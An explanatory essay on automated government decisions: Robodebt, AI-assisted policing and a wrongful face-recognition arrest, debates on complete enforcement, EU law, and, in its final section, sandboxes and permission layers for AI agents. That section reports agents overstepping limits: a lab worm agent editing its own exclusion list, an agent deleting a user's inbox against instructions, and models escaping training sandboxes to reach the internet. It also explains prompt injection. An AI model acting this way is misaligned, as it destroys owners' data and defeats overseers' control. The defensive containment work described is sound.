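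Appeals failed to stop the scheme because each one settled only a single person's debt. The tribunal could set that debt aside, but it didn't publish these first-instance decisions, so the next person to appeal couldn't build on them. If, for example, 2% of the people with false debts appealed and all of them won, the department would still keep the money from the other 98%.

Sun, a technology lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is true but incomplete. The scheme ran largely by hand in its first year, and even then the use of averaging rose dramatically. In February 2017 the government added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but the scheme kept producing unlawful debts for more than two and a half years. An official who must apply a bad formula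 is no better a safeguard than the computer. The scheme lacked anyone with the duty to look for evidence and the power to drop the case.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake at almost the same time. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in claims and send questionnaires. The software alone could find people guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within about ten days. They then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so the state demanded US$5,000 from someone who had received US$1,000, and could take it from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the cases the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, by contrast, people made the decisions. The tax authority's software gave applications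 a risk score, which could be higher for applicants without Dutch nationality, and officials examined the riskiest ones. Because the authority read the law as all or nothing, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The scandal ruined thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

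Human review before the penalty would have prevented most of the harm in Michigan, but it did not prevent the harm in the Netherlands, where officials and judges were applying a disproportionate rule.

### The case for automating anyway

UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, told the Commission that Robodebt was an example of automation done badly, not of the dangers of automation. This view has considerable merit. The department wanted to clear 860,000 discrepancies, which would take about 500 people a year at one hour each, and a welfare system that never checks anything will eventually lose public support. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the possible benefits of automation.

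Robodebt can make consistency seem less valuable than it is. *Refugee Roulette*, an American study from 2007, found that Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another, with no software involved. Such unfairness is hard to detect and almost impossible to undo, because nobody can list the people who lost because of the judge they were assigned. Australia could at least identify the debts that were based on averaging and cancel them all.

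Better data would also have removed the need for averaging. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and a program with those figures can do the fortnightly calculation more reliably than a tired clerk. But "done badly" is too mild a description of Robodebt if it suggests an engineering mistake, because the department knew from its own test that the method gave wrong results. Good engineers could not have fixed the system while its owners needed those errors to meet their savings target.

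### Four safeguards, and what Australia has done about them

The cases suggest that any automated decision that can cost a citizen money needs a basis in law, a human review before the penalty, a notice that gives reasons, and an effective way to appeal.

A check of the legal basis would have stopped Robodebt in 2015. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that every new proposal to Cabinet state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached. It also recommends that the government consider one legal framework for all automated decisions and a body to audit them. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. On automated decisions, it promised only to consider the matter, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

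Three years later, the government is still considering the framework. A public consultation on it closed in January 2025, and by 5 November 2026 the government had not said when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision, explain the reasons and guarantee a review. The lower house has not yet passed the bill.

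A notice that gives reasons is probably the cheapest of the four safeguards. An appeal is of little use to someone who can't see the mistake, and the woman in the example would have seen what was wrong if her letter had included the line "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight".

Australia has made more progress on appeals, replacing its old tribunal with a new one in October 2024. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, assesses the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He concludes that they protect individual rights better than before and have some untested potential against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper causes.

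Human review is the weakest point. Australia now uses an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool to help decide how much home care an elderly person gets. It allocates support and imposes no penalties, but it resembles Robodebt in limiting human control. Assessors enter a person's information but can't change the result, even if it is clinically wrong. In a report, Ombudsman Iain Anderson called the algorithm unfair and short of proper human control, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian site relaying The Guardian's account. He also found that the responsible department had not carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. Under a procedure announced in July, assessors can refer wrong results to the health department. Anderson doubts that this is enough and wants the law to let assessors correct results themselves.

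## AI policing and the prospect of complete enforcement

American police use AI mainly to find suspects, and officers, prosecutors and judges still decide whom to arrest and charge. Unlike Australia's home-care assessors, they can reject the software's suggestions, but this did not prevent Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, from being jailed for more than five months in 2025. Critics also fear a much larger system, in which software would detect every breach of every law and punish it immediately.

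### What American police have in 2026

An automated licence-plate reader photographs every passing car and converts the plate into text. A single camera shows only that a car passed one spot, but a network can show the car's movements over days or weeks, as Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) explains.

The leading American supplier is Flock Safety, founded in 2017. Its cameras also record a car's make, colour and details such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Police can search readings nationwide through the company's network, according to The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras*. In August 2026 Flock claimed more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Volunteer mappers have found about 110,000, and a private researcher has listed 175,000. Coverage varies widely, from 80 mapped cameras per 100,000 residents in Georgia to a single camera in all of Alaska.

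Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the most similar lists. Each result comes with a similarity score, which measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. People can badly misread such a score. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a case in Reno, Nevada, where a casino's system mistook Jason Killinger for a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name, but the officer speculated that an employee of the licensing office had helped him get a false one. A former guard at the casino has since testified that up to a dozen false alerts a day came with a score of 100%.

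Many cities bring these tools together in a real-time crime centre, a control room for camera feeds, plate readings and other data. Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the centres' national association counts 300 such cities, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counts 150. Tokson's *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) puts the networks in Chicago and New York at thousands or tens of thousands of cameras. Officers can search the footage for a particular car or piece of clothing. The software can also flag unusual activity, such as a car outside a shop after closing time.

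The Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of face recognition and its monitoring of social media, according to a report cited in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney. Those monitored include immigrants, journalists, legal observers and protesters. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that by June 2025 the department's immigration agency, ICE, had agreed to contracts worth at least $3.6 million with the face recognition company Clearview AI.

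Flock maintains that it has no contract with ICE and that its customers decide who sees their data. This is only partly reassuring, because a local police force can choose to share its data with ICE. Cleveland restricted immigration-related searches when it renewed its contract, according to the Romanian news report *Orașe americane încep să renunțe la camerele inteligente care urmăresc mașinile*. The report also describes a Texas officer sentenced to prison in September 2026 for using Flock to follow his former girlfriend and her family. The company now requires a case code for every search and has cut the standard storage period for new customers from 30 days to seven. An officer can still make up a code, so the requirement will deter misuse only if somebody checks the codes.

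### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a separate fraud that also involved a fake Army card. They ran the photograph on that card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures copied from the internet. It returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who was 50 and lived more than 1,000 miles away.

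Sottile (2026) reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that West Fargo police considered the evidence too weak to charge anyone but passed Lipps's name to Fargo police. A detective there compared images of the suspect with her driving licence and social media pictures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, he concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the thief. A judge signed a nationwide warrant on 1 July, and US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting.

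She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. The reason for the delay is unclear, but her own complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), mentions alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee matter that had to be resolved first. The false match may therefore not explain all of her time in Tennessee, though it does explain the 55 days in North Dakota, where a judge set bail at $100,000 and she couldn't pay.

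Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) reports that, according to police, Fargo learned only on 5 December that Lipps was in the local jail, but her lawyers have seen a 14 July email telling several North Dakota law enforcement staff of her arrest. She was freed by bank records showing that she had been buying cigarettes and depositing benefit cheques in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days, having lost her home, car and dog. Prosecutors dropped the charges in a form that lets them bring new ones.

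Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. The software had searched only for the face on the fake card. A fake card may not show the person using it, so even a correct match would not have established who was in the bank.

The size of the database also made false matches more likely. If a program wrongly matched only one unrelated photograph in ten million, a search of three billion photographs would still produce about 300 false matches. If the thief's picture isn't in the database, every match is false. The detective's comparison by eye added little, because the software had already picked out someone who looked like the suspect. Lipps's complaint says that she did not even look much like the woman on the surveillance video and that their tattoos differed. Checking where she had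 been would have provided independent evidence, but her lawyers say they have seen no sign that the police did so.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. In its answer, Fargo acknowledges that it had no written face recognition policy and gave its officers no training of its own. But it denies that the detective relied on the match alone and argues that any fault lies with Lipps or with others outside its control, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city wants the court to dismiss the case permanently.

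Lipps is at least the ninth American known to have gone through such an arrest. Nine is a small number for a tool that hundreds of police forces use, but it includes only people who could show that the police were wrong, which somebody who was home alone on the day of the crime may never be able to do.

Warnings have done little to prevent wrongful arrests. Clearview requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". The American Civil Liberties Union found that in at least five of seven wrongful arrests, police had been explicitly warned that a face recognition match does not justify an arrest. Detroit agreed to a firmer rule in 2024, under which its police need independent evidence before they use a match to seek a warrant. Fargo now lets only its investigations division use face recognition and sends pictures to state or federal specialists. West Fargo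 will keep using Clearview and sharing it, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*.

### A speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour

The Lipps case required a detective, a judge and armed marshals. Critics worry most about a scenario in which a breach would lead to a penalty without any of them.

Lawmakers have traditionally had two ways to write a law. A rule, such as a limit of 50 miles per hour, is easy to apply but too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, fits every situation, but drivers may not know what it required of them until a court decides. In 2017 the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that technology would replace both with microdirectives, orders fitted to one person at one moment. The legislature would set a goal such as road safety, and software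 would turn it into instructions. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) quotes their example of a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) describe how people under such a system might receive legal instructions all day about crossing the street, driving to work or posting online. The system would detect when somebody ignored an instruction, and prosecutors would use that as evidence. In their 2026 essay, the person is fined immediately.

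Some enforcement is already automated. A speed camera can trigger an automatic ticket, which the car's owner must often pay unless he names another driver. Copyright owners use programs that search the internet for their material and send notices demanding its removal. Penney and Schneier regard these notices as early microdirectives, since each one tells a particular recipient to remove something or show that it is lawful. The comparison slightly overstates the software's role, because the notice comes from a private company and doesn't settle any legal question. But a website that receives thousands of notices has good reason to comply before checking whether each one is justified.

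The prospect of complete enforcement comes from cheap detection. An officer can watch only one crossing at a time, so the police ignore nearly all jaywalking. Once a city has cameras and software that recognises jaywalking, checking another crossing costs very little, and a fine can cover that cost.

The effect on penalties would be enormous. Suppose a driver speeds on 250 days a year, the police catch one offence in 500 and the fine is $150. On average she pays

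*250 × 1/500 × $150 = $75 a year.*

If a system caught every offence, the same habit would cost her $37,500 a year. She would no doubt slow down long before that, but one careless month would cost more than $3,000. To keep her yearly bill at $75, the legislature would have to cut the fine to 30 cents, which is more like a road toll than a punishment. Lawmakers set today's penalties assuming that most offenders get away with it. A government that automated detection without lowering the penalties would therefore make the law far harsher, even if it passed no new laws.

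### The case against complete enforcement

Lawmakers also assume that whoever enforces a law will use judgement. They can forbid jaywalking in one sentence because they expect a police officer to ignore a man who crosses an empty street at three in the morning. Microdirectives are supposed to make this discretion unnecessary by accounting for the empty street in advance. But software can only use facts that someone decided to record. Someone must also decide how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save a driver a minute, which is a political choice that more data cannot settle.

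Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, describes a danger that could arrive much sooner. Pervasive surveillance may give the police grounds to arrest almost anyone for speeding or jaywalking, and under American law an arrest lets them search the person and often the car. They could then choose their targets for political or discriminatory reasons. This would be discretion in its worst form, since everyone would be guilty of something. A government would need complete detection to do this, but not complete enforcement.

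Schneier and Penney's main concern is that bad laws would stop changing. Their examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Many people first considered both immoral, then came to accept them while they were still illegal, and legalization followed. During that middle period, people who broke the law showed everybody else that nothing terrible happened. If surveillance had caught or deterred all of them, the public would have had much less reason to change its mind.

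A good counterargument is that strict enforcement can lead voters to demand the repeal of bad laws. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get rid of such laws. If every driver were fined for going one mile per hour over the limit, voters would soon demand a different limit. But this works only when a law hurts enough voters, or voters with enough influence. A ban on a small minority's private life could remain in force for generations however strictly the police enforced it, so Schneier and Penney are right about the cases that matter most to them.

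People who are being watched also tend to conform, even when they do nothing illegal. Penney's research finds that personal legal threats from someone in authority make people less willing to speak and act freely. Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, saw conformity under surveillance as an advantage: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we’re constantly recording and reporting." Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. This evidence is suggestive, but agencies may acquire these systems for reasons that also affect protests, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the surveillance causes.

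Tokson's strongest argument is that automating the police removes people who might refuse an order or expose it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, he sent soldiers to take over the parliament, where staff and politicians barricaded the doors. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. An appeal to shame would not have worked on a machine. An automated police force also needs fewer people, so a would-be dictator has fewer officers to win over, and fewer officers can tell a newspaper what is going on.

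This argument is strongest against armed robots and weakest against speed cameras, since an officer who refuses to issue a speeding ticket does little to protect democracy. New York's robot dogs and similar robots elsewhere still depend on human operators for much of what they do. Tokson wants to keep it that way. He would never let a police robot use deadly force to protect itself, and in most cases where deadly force might protect a person, he would leave the decision to a human operator.

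### Günther's two false ideals

Klaus Günther, a legal philosopher in Frankfurt, objects to complete enforcement as a goal. He distinguishes between a perfect law, which is precise enough to give a single correct answer in every situation, and perfect compliance, in which nobody breaks the law because it is impossible to do so. People often pursue these two ideals together.

His examples of compliance show technology gradually replacing a person's decision to comply. A speed limit sign leaves the decision to the driver. A speed bump jolts her car if she drives over it fast, but she can still choose to do so. A device that slows the car by itself removes the choice. Since July 2024 all new cars in the European Union must have a speed assistant, but the driver can override it, so it is closer to a repeated warning than to a device that removes the choice.

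The first of Günther's two main objections concerns power and solidarity. The state would know everything about each citizen, who would see only her own directives. Drivers who share a speed limit of 50 can complain about it together, but a driver with a personal limit of 51.2 can't tell whether her neighbour's is higher, or why, and has nobody to protest with. The officials who operate the system would also in effect make the law, which is the legislature's job.

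The second is that people who never have to decide whether to obey may lose the ability to judge right and wrong, and therefore to criticise the law. Günther offers little evidence for this. Drivers have had automatic gearboxes and seat-belt alarms for decades without obvious moral decline. The worry becomes more plausible if instructions cover the whole day, as in Penney and Schneier's scenario, because people would then rarely practise judging for themselves.

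Günther admits that it's a matter of degree. He finds it hard to object to a chip that stops a drunk person from starting a car, or to software that helps a judge consider more of the circumstances. The objection about solidarity suggests drawing the line at secret personal limits, however well they are calculated. Citizens can't debate these limits or vote against them, as they can with an ignition lock that applies the same known rule to everyone.

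### The best replies

Defenders of automated enforcement can first argue that it treats people equally. Discretion spares the man on the empty street, but it also allows an officer to stop a Black driver and wave a white one through. A speed camera measures every driver's speed in the same way. The large differences between American asylum judges' decisions show how unfair human judgement can be.

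Automated enforcement can still treat groups unequally. Face recognition in the United States has been less accurate for women and for Black, East Asian and American Indian people, according to Tokson, so its mistakes affect them more. And even if the cameras are neutral, most of the people fined will be poor if the city puts most of its cameras in poor districts. Both problems are easier to measure and correct than the prejudices of individual officers, if the police publish the figures.

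Automation could also reduce arbitrary stops. American police can use a minor traffic offence as an excuse to stop a driver they want to search, and such encounters sometimes turn violent. Using cameras to detect offences and sending fines by post avoids these encounters, but only if the cameras replace the stops instead of adding to them.

Surveillance can also help police solve or prevent crimes, and finding stolen cars and missing people is a good reason to want cameras. Flock estimates that its cameras helped in more than a million investigations in 2025. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of those cases the police would have solved anyway. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that police forces are adopting new technology very quickly with little evidence that it works.

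The most ambitious reply is that people who care about freedom should not only resist AI in criminal law but also demand that prediction lead to less punishment. AI is entering so many products and services that nobody is likely to keep it out, and if these people only resist, others will design the system without them.

For example, a system that tracked all traffic could tell pedestrians anywhere on a street when they could cross safely, and warn drivers about them. The city would then hardly need crosswalks or a law against jaywalking. Similarly, if software predicted an assault, officers, perhaps with a social worker, could prevent it and let the person go. They would do the same if he tried again. The government would also have to abolish offences for acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them, stop using minor offences as an excuse for searches, and avoid targeting people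 for their supposed bad character.

This is much more attractive than a world of instant fines, but it requires the same surveillance. If one government tracks every pedestrian to help them cross the road, the next could use the same system to fine them. The proposal therefore depends on legal limits that survive a change of government. It also needs software that predicts assaults far better than anything the police have now.

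Resistance has also been more successful than its critics expect. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, a campaign group in California, counts 214 American cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. In September the board of New Hanover County in North Carolina voted 4–0 to end a $219,000 contract after residents protested, according to The New Republic. Several board members said they hadn't known the details of the agreement between the sheriff and the company. Still, 214 is less than 4% of the 6,000 communities in which Flock claims to have cameras, and residents of a county without them are still recorded when they drive into one that has them.

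### How far away is it?

| Stage | In use in the United States | What complete enforcement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Plate readers, face searches, alerts for unusual activity | Software that identifies everyone and recognises every kind of offence |
| Deciding | Officers, prosecutors and judges, with software for some traffic offences | Software that interprets the law in most cases |
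| Imposing | Arrests by people, fines by post | Immediate penalties without human approval |

Detection has advanced furthest, but recording a car's position is much easier than recognising an offence. A plate reader can show that a car was outside a bank, but not whether anyone robbed the bank. Systems that try to recognise danger directly have made mistakes. In 2025 armed police handcuffed and searched a high school student near Baltimore because an AI security system mistook his empty Doritos bag for a gun.

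Detection is still incomplete partly because the data is split among organisations such as shops, phone companies and local police. The gap could shrink without better AI if they connected their systems, or if identity checks meant to keep bots off websites also recorded what people do there.

Decisions about whether someone broke the law are much further from full automation. Speed cameras can automate these decisions because the question is simple and the penalty is small, but whether a push in a bar was an assault depends on what the people involved intended and what happened before. The Center for Humane Technology clarified that an AI agent for police work discussed on its podcast was theoretical. No government is known to issue microdirectives of the kind Casey and Niblett described.

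Automatic penalties are technically the easiest part, since a computer can charge a credit card in a second, but law and politics hold them back. The nearest thing to an instant penalty for ordinary conduct is a case from China described by Schneier and Penney. Lao Duan was blacklisted after he lost his job and failed to repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a busy junction, and a large screen displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. The system punished him by shaming him in public, without a police officer. However, it only had to recognise a man who was already on a list, which is far simpler than judging his conduct.

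The United States could therefore detect nearly all of people's movements while most penalties still required a human decision. That makes Tokson's warning about selective enforcement more urgent than the warnings about microdirectives. He proposes that police search camera footage only after someone has reported a serious crime, and only for places or people obviously connected to it. He would also stop the software from generating crime reports by itself. These limits would preserve much of the benefit for burglary victims and make it harder to gather evidence of small offences by a political opponent. But at the start of 2025 only 15 states had any law on police use of face recognition, and North Dakota was not among them.

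### What European law forbids

The European Union has gone further. Article 5 of its AI Act bans a number of uses outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Four of them bear on policing:

- building face recognition databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
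- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- identifying people by their faces or other bodily features at a distance and in real time, in public places, for law enforcement.

The first describes how Clearview built its database. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined the company under older law.

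The ban on real-time identification has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder and armed robbery but not bank fraud. A country must first pass a law permitting this use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours.

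These bans don't cover plate readers, which identify cars rather than bodies. The ban on predicting crime doesn't apply to software that helps a person assess a suspect based on facts already linked to a crime. Systems used exclusively for national security are exempt from the whole Act, and governments may be tempted to interpret that exemption broadly.

The EU's AI Act also allows searching a database for a face after the event, but classifies it as high-risk and sets conditions on its use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system understand its limits, know that people tend to trust it too much, and are able to ignore its result or stop it. Two competent people must separately confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. The Act also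 forbids the police to take a decision that harms someone based solely on such a match.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. They will now apply to police systems from 2 December 2027. Until then, the main protection against automated decisions comes from data protection law, which is older than the AI Act and applies whether or not a system uses AI.

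Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for cases where a law permits the decision and protects the person's interests. A European scheme like Robodebt would fall under this article, though a parliament could authorise it with suitable safeguards. A separate directive for the police similarly prohibits solely automated decisions that harm people unless a law permits them and guarantees at least the right to have a human step in.

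Whether the law applies therefore depends on the word "solely". In Fargo a detective looked at the photographs, prosecutors handled the file and a judge signed the warrant. A European police force could point to similar steps and argue that software had decided nothing. The EU's highest court has made that argument harder in at least one field, lending. It ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan. The case was decided under the general regulation, so it remains open whether a court would treat a face match the same way if a detective relied heavily on it.

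## Sandboxes and outbound filters around a single agent

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, whereas the law restricts the people who use it, often only after it has done harm. Guan and colleagues needed an especially good sandbox for their June 2026 experiment because they had built a worm and wanted to run it in a university laboratory. The worm had to be able to attack every machine on the test network but unable to reach any other.

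### Keeping a worm in a laboratory

A program's privileges determine what it may read, change or switch off on a computer, and an administrator may do almost anything. The worm tried to become administrator of each machine it entered, which would have let it switch off any firewall installed there. The researchers therefore put every important control on a level where the agent had no privileges.

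They soon had proof that this was necessary. As an extra precaution, they had included a list of addresses not to attack in the worm's code. At various points the agent edited the list to remove an address it had chosen, but the controls outside its reach still stopped it.

Those controls ran on the hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each one looks from the inside like a complete computer with its own operating system. Its administrator has full control inside it but no power outside it. The processor keeps the machines' memory separate, and the hypervisor handles everything they send. Cloud companies use the same kind of hypervisor to keep their customers' programs apart. Containers, a lighter kind of sandbox, share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose the host.

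When a copy of the worm tries to install software from the internet, its request first reaches a firewall on the hypervisor that blocks everything the researchers haven't expressly allowed, a policy known as default-deny. They allowed traffic within the test network, ordinary web requests, and five supporting services, including a clock and the language model. Default-deny makes omissions easier to notice, because a forgotten entry usually stops a program from working and somebody complains. A firewall that blocks only known bad destinations gives no warning when somebody forgets to list one.

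The firewall redirected the worm's web requests to a proxy, a server that answers on behalf of other servers. The proxy held copies of software that the researchers had collected before the experiment. If it had the requested file, the worm received it; otherwise, the worm got an error message. The worm could therefore install most of what it needed, as on a real company network, without sending anything outside. In July, OpenAI's agents also got their software from an internal service, but that service was connected to the internet.

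The proxy and the server that looks up website names both have network connections, so either could pass on a request by mistake. The researchers therefore also blocked outgoing connections from the laboratory's own servers before starting the worm. This block matters most for web requests, because the firewall is set to let them through to the proxy.

Another layer guards against accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on an office laptop. Each copy must obtain a permit before it runs, and the server that issues permits rejects requests from outside the test network. Guan and colleagues don't count this as a security barrier, since anyone with the source code could delete the check.

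Software also monitors the other layers. Every 60 seconds, one program checks the rule that sends web requests to the proxy and restores it if it is missing. Another blocks new permits if any containment rule is missing. The worm could rewrite its own logs, so the researchers also inspected the machines from outside to find out what it had done.

Layers like these help only if they fail separately. Suppose each of two layers fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If the same administrator sets up both from the same faulty template, both can fail together on one day in a hundred.

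### The mistakes that remained

Guan and colleagues report that the worm never escaped. Nobody outside the team has confirmed this, and the paper is still under peer review, but they are unusually open about their mistakes. A review after the experiments found that one firewall rule was too loose, though they judged the risk to be low. They had also forgotten to install a security certificate in one part of the test network.

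In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the whole test network. The copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

The passwords didn't work on anything outside the test network, so its outer boundary held. Inside the network, one file had made the differences between 33 machines almost irrelevant. An ordinary company faces the same risk if it gives several agents one powerful account. Separate accounts with few permissions limit the damage and let the company cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

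The hypervisor is also software, and a serious flaw in it would undermine all the layers at once. Five of the virtual machines had direct access to a GPU, which weakened their isolation. The researchers don't claim to match the protection at large cloud companies, but a competent university team could build their design, since most of its components are standard and freely available.

### An agent that has to send email

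Unlike a worm in a laboratory, most useful agents have legitimate reasons to contact outside systems. An outbound filter can control whether an agent contacts a mail server, but it can't distinguish a reply to a colleague from a command to delete the whole mailbox. Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain* describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, deleted every message in its owner's Gmail inbox despite an instruction to wait for confirmation.

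The owner's instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow. A permission layer turns such an instruction into a check that the agent has to pass. Security researcher Niels Provos built a prototype, IronCurtain, which he named after the fireproof barrier between a theatre's stage and its audience. Provos, in *IronCurtain*, describes a design that works roughly as follows:

1. The owner writes a policy in plain English.
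2. A language model translates it into fixed rules. Further steps test the rules for gaps and compare them with the original wording.
3. The agent writes a short program in an isolated space with no access to files or the network. The program can only request named actions, such as sending an email to a particular address.
4. A separate, trusted program compares each request with the rules. As Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) explains, it can allow the action, deny it or ask a person.
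5. If the action is allowed, another program carries it out. That program holds the necessary password, which the agent never sees.

The language model finishes translating before the agent starts work. Provos doesn't want a model to enforce the policy, because it might block a dangerous action one day and approve it the next. The agent also has no control over the program that checks its actions, which is consistent with the rule that Guan and colleagues adopted.

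IronCurtain's website gives a sample policy for email. The agent may read everything and write to people in the owner's contacts. It must ask before writing to anyone else, and may never delete anything permanently. The prototype's published feature list covers files, code repositories and web pages but doesn't include an email tool, so the following example illustrates the design and isn't a test result. Suppose a choir's secretary tells her agent to arrange Saturday's rehearsal and tidy her inbox.

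| What the agent tries to do | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's messages | Allowed | The policy permits all reading |
| Answer a singer in her contacts | Allowed | Known recipient |
| Ask a church hall for its prices | She decides | The hall isn't in her contacts |
| Move old newsletters to the bin | She decides | The policy doesn't clearly cover it |
| Empty the bin | Refused | Permanent deletion |
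| Copy the mailbox to a website | Refused | No permitted action does this, and the agent has no network access of its own |

When the trusted program refuses a request, it shows the agent which part of the policy caused the refusal. Provos hopes this will bring a confused model back to its task. Every decision also goes into a log, which the secretary can use to improve the policy.

The policy greatly reduces the number of requests the owner has to review. If the agent sends 40 messages a day and four go to strangers, she reviews four requests instead of 40 and is more likely to read each one. Provos also offers an automatic approver, a model that allows an action if the owner's instruction plainly covers it. This reduces the requests further, but the model can approve something by mistake, so it stays off unless the owner turns it on.

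The rules limit what kind of action the agent can take, but a permitted action can still be a mistake. If the agent wrongly tells the whole choir to come on Sunday, every message goes out because every recipient is in the contacts. The model may also mistake text in a stranger's email for an instruction from its owner, a problem called prompt injection that nobody has solved. IronCurtain was built on the assumption that this will happen sooner or later. A misled agent could still embarrass the secretary in front of her singers, but it couldn't destroy her mail.

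Provos writes on IronCurtain's site that there is a "strong tension between secure and high utility" because people seldom state exactly what they want and the agent has to guess. A policy strict enough to prevent every wrong guess would also prevent most useful work.

Mail providers usually can't issue a key that only allows replies to contacts, so IronCurtain holds a key to much more of the account and restricts its use. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists overly broad keys among the common weaknesses. It recommends treating whatever a model writes as untrusted code and warns that no single safeguard is reliable. That warning applies to IronCurtain, since a flaw in its trusted program would put the broad key at risk.

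Kaspersky, a security company, considers the design a major step forward but not yet a solution. It points out that nobody has shown how accurately the system turns English into rules, and that installing it takes serious engineering skill. Both points are fair, but the first matters more because an owner who can't read the rules has to trust the translation. Kaspersky's complaint that IronCurtain needs a lot of computing power applies mainly to the version that puts a complete agent in a container. The version described above uses much lighter isolation.

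### What OpenAI rebuilt

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped every research-cluster job in which a leading model could run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then examined the jobs one by one. By 18 August a significant number were still waiting, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". It had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced the number of permanent privileges, and designed the new network controls so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

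On 20 September a model in training reached it anyway because the system that looks up website names was misconfigured. A misconfiguration isn't quite the same as a compromised service, but it led to the outcome the controls were supposed to prevent. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models until 1 October.

The monitors worked better than the containment. They flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is better evidence for the monitors than OpenAI's claim that they would have caught the July attack early, because nobody had designed them with the September breach in mind.

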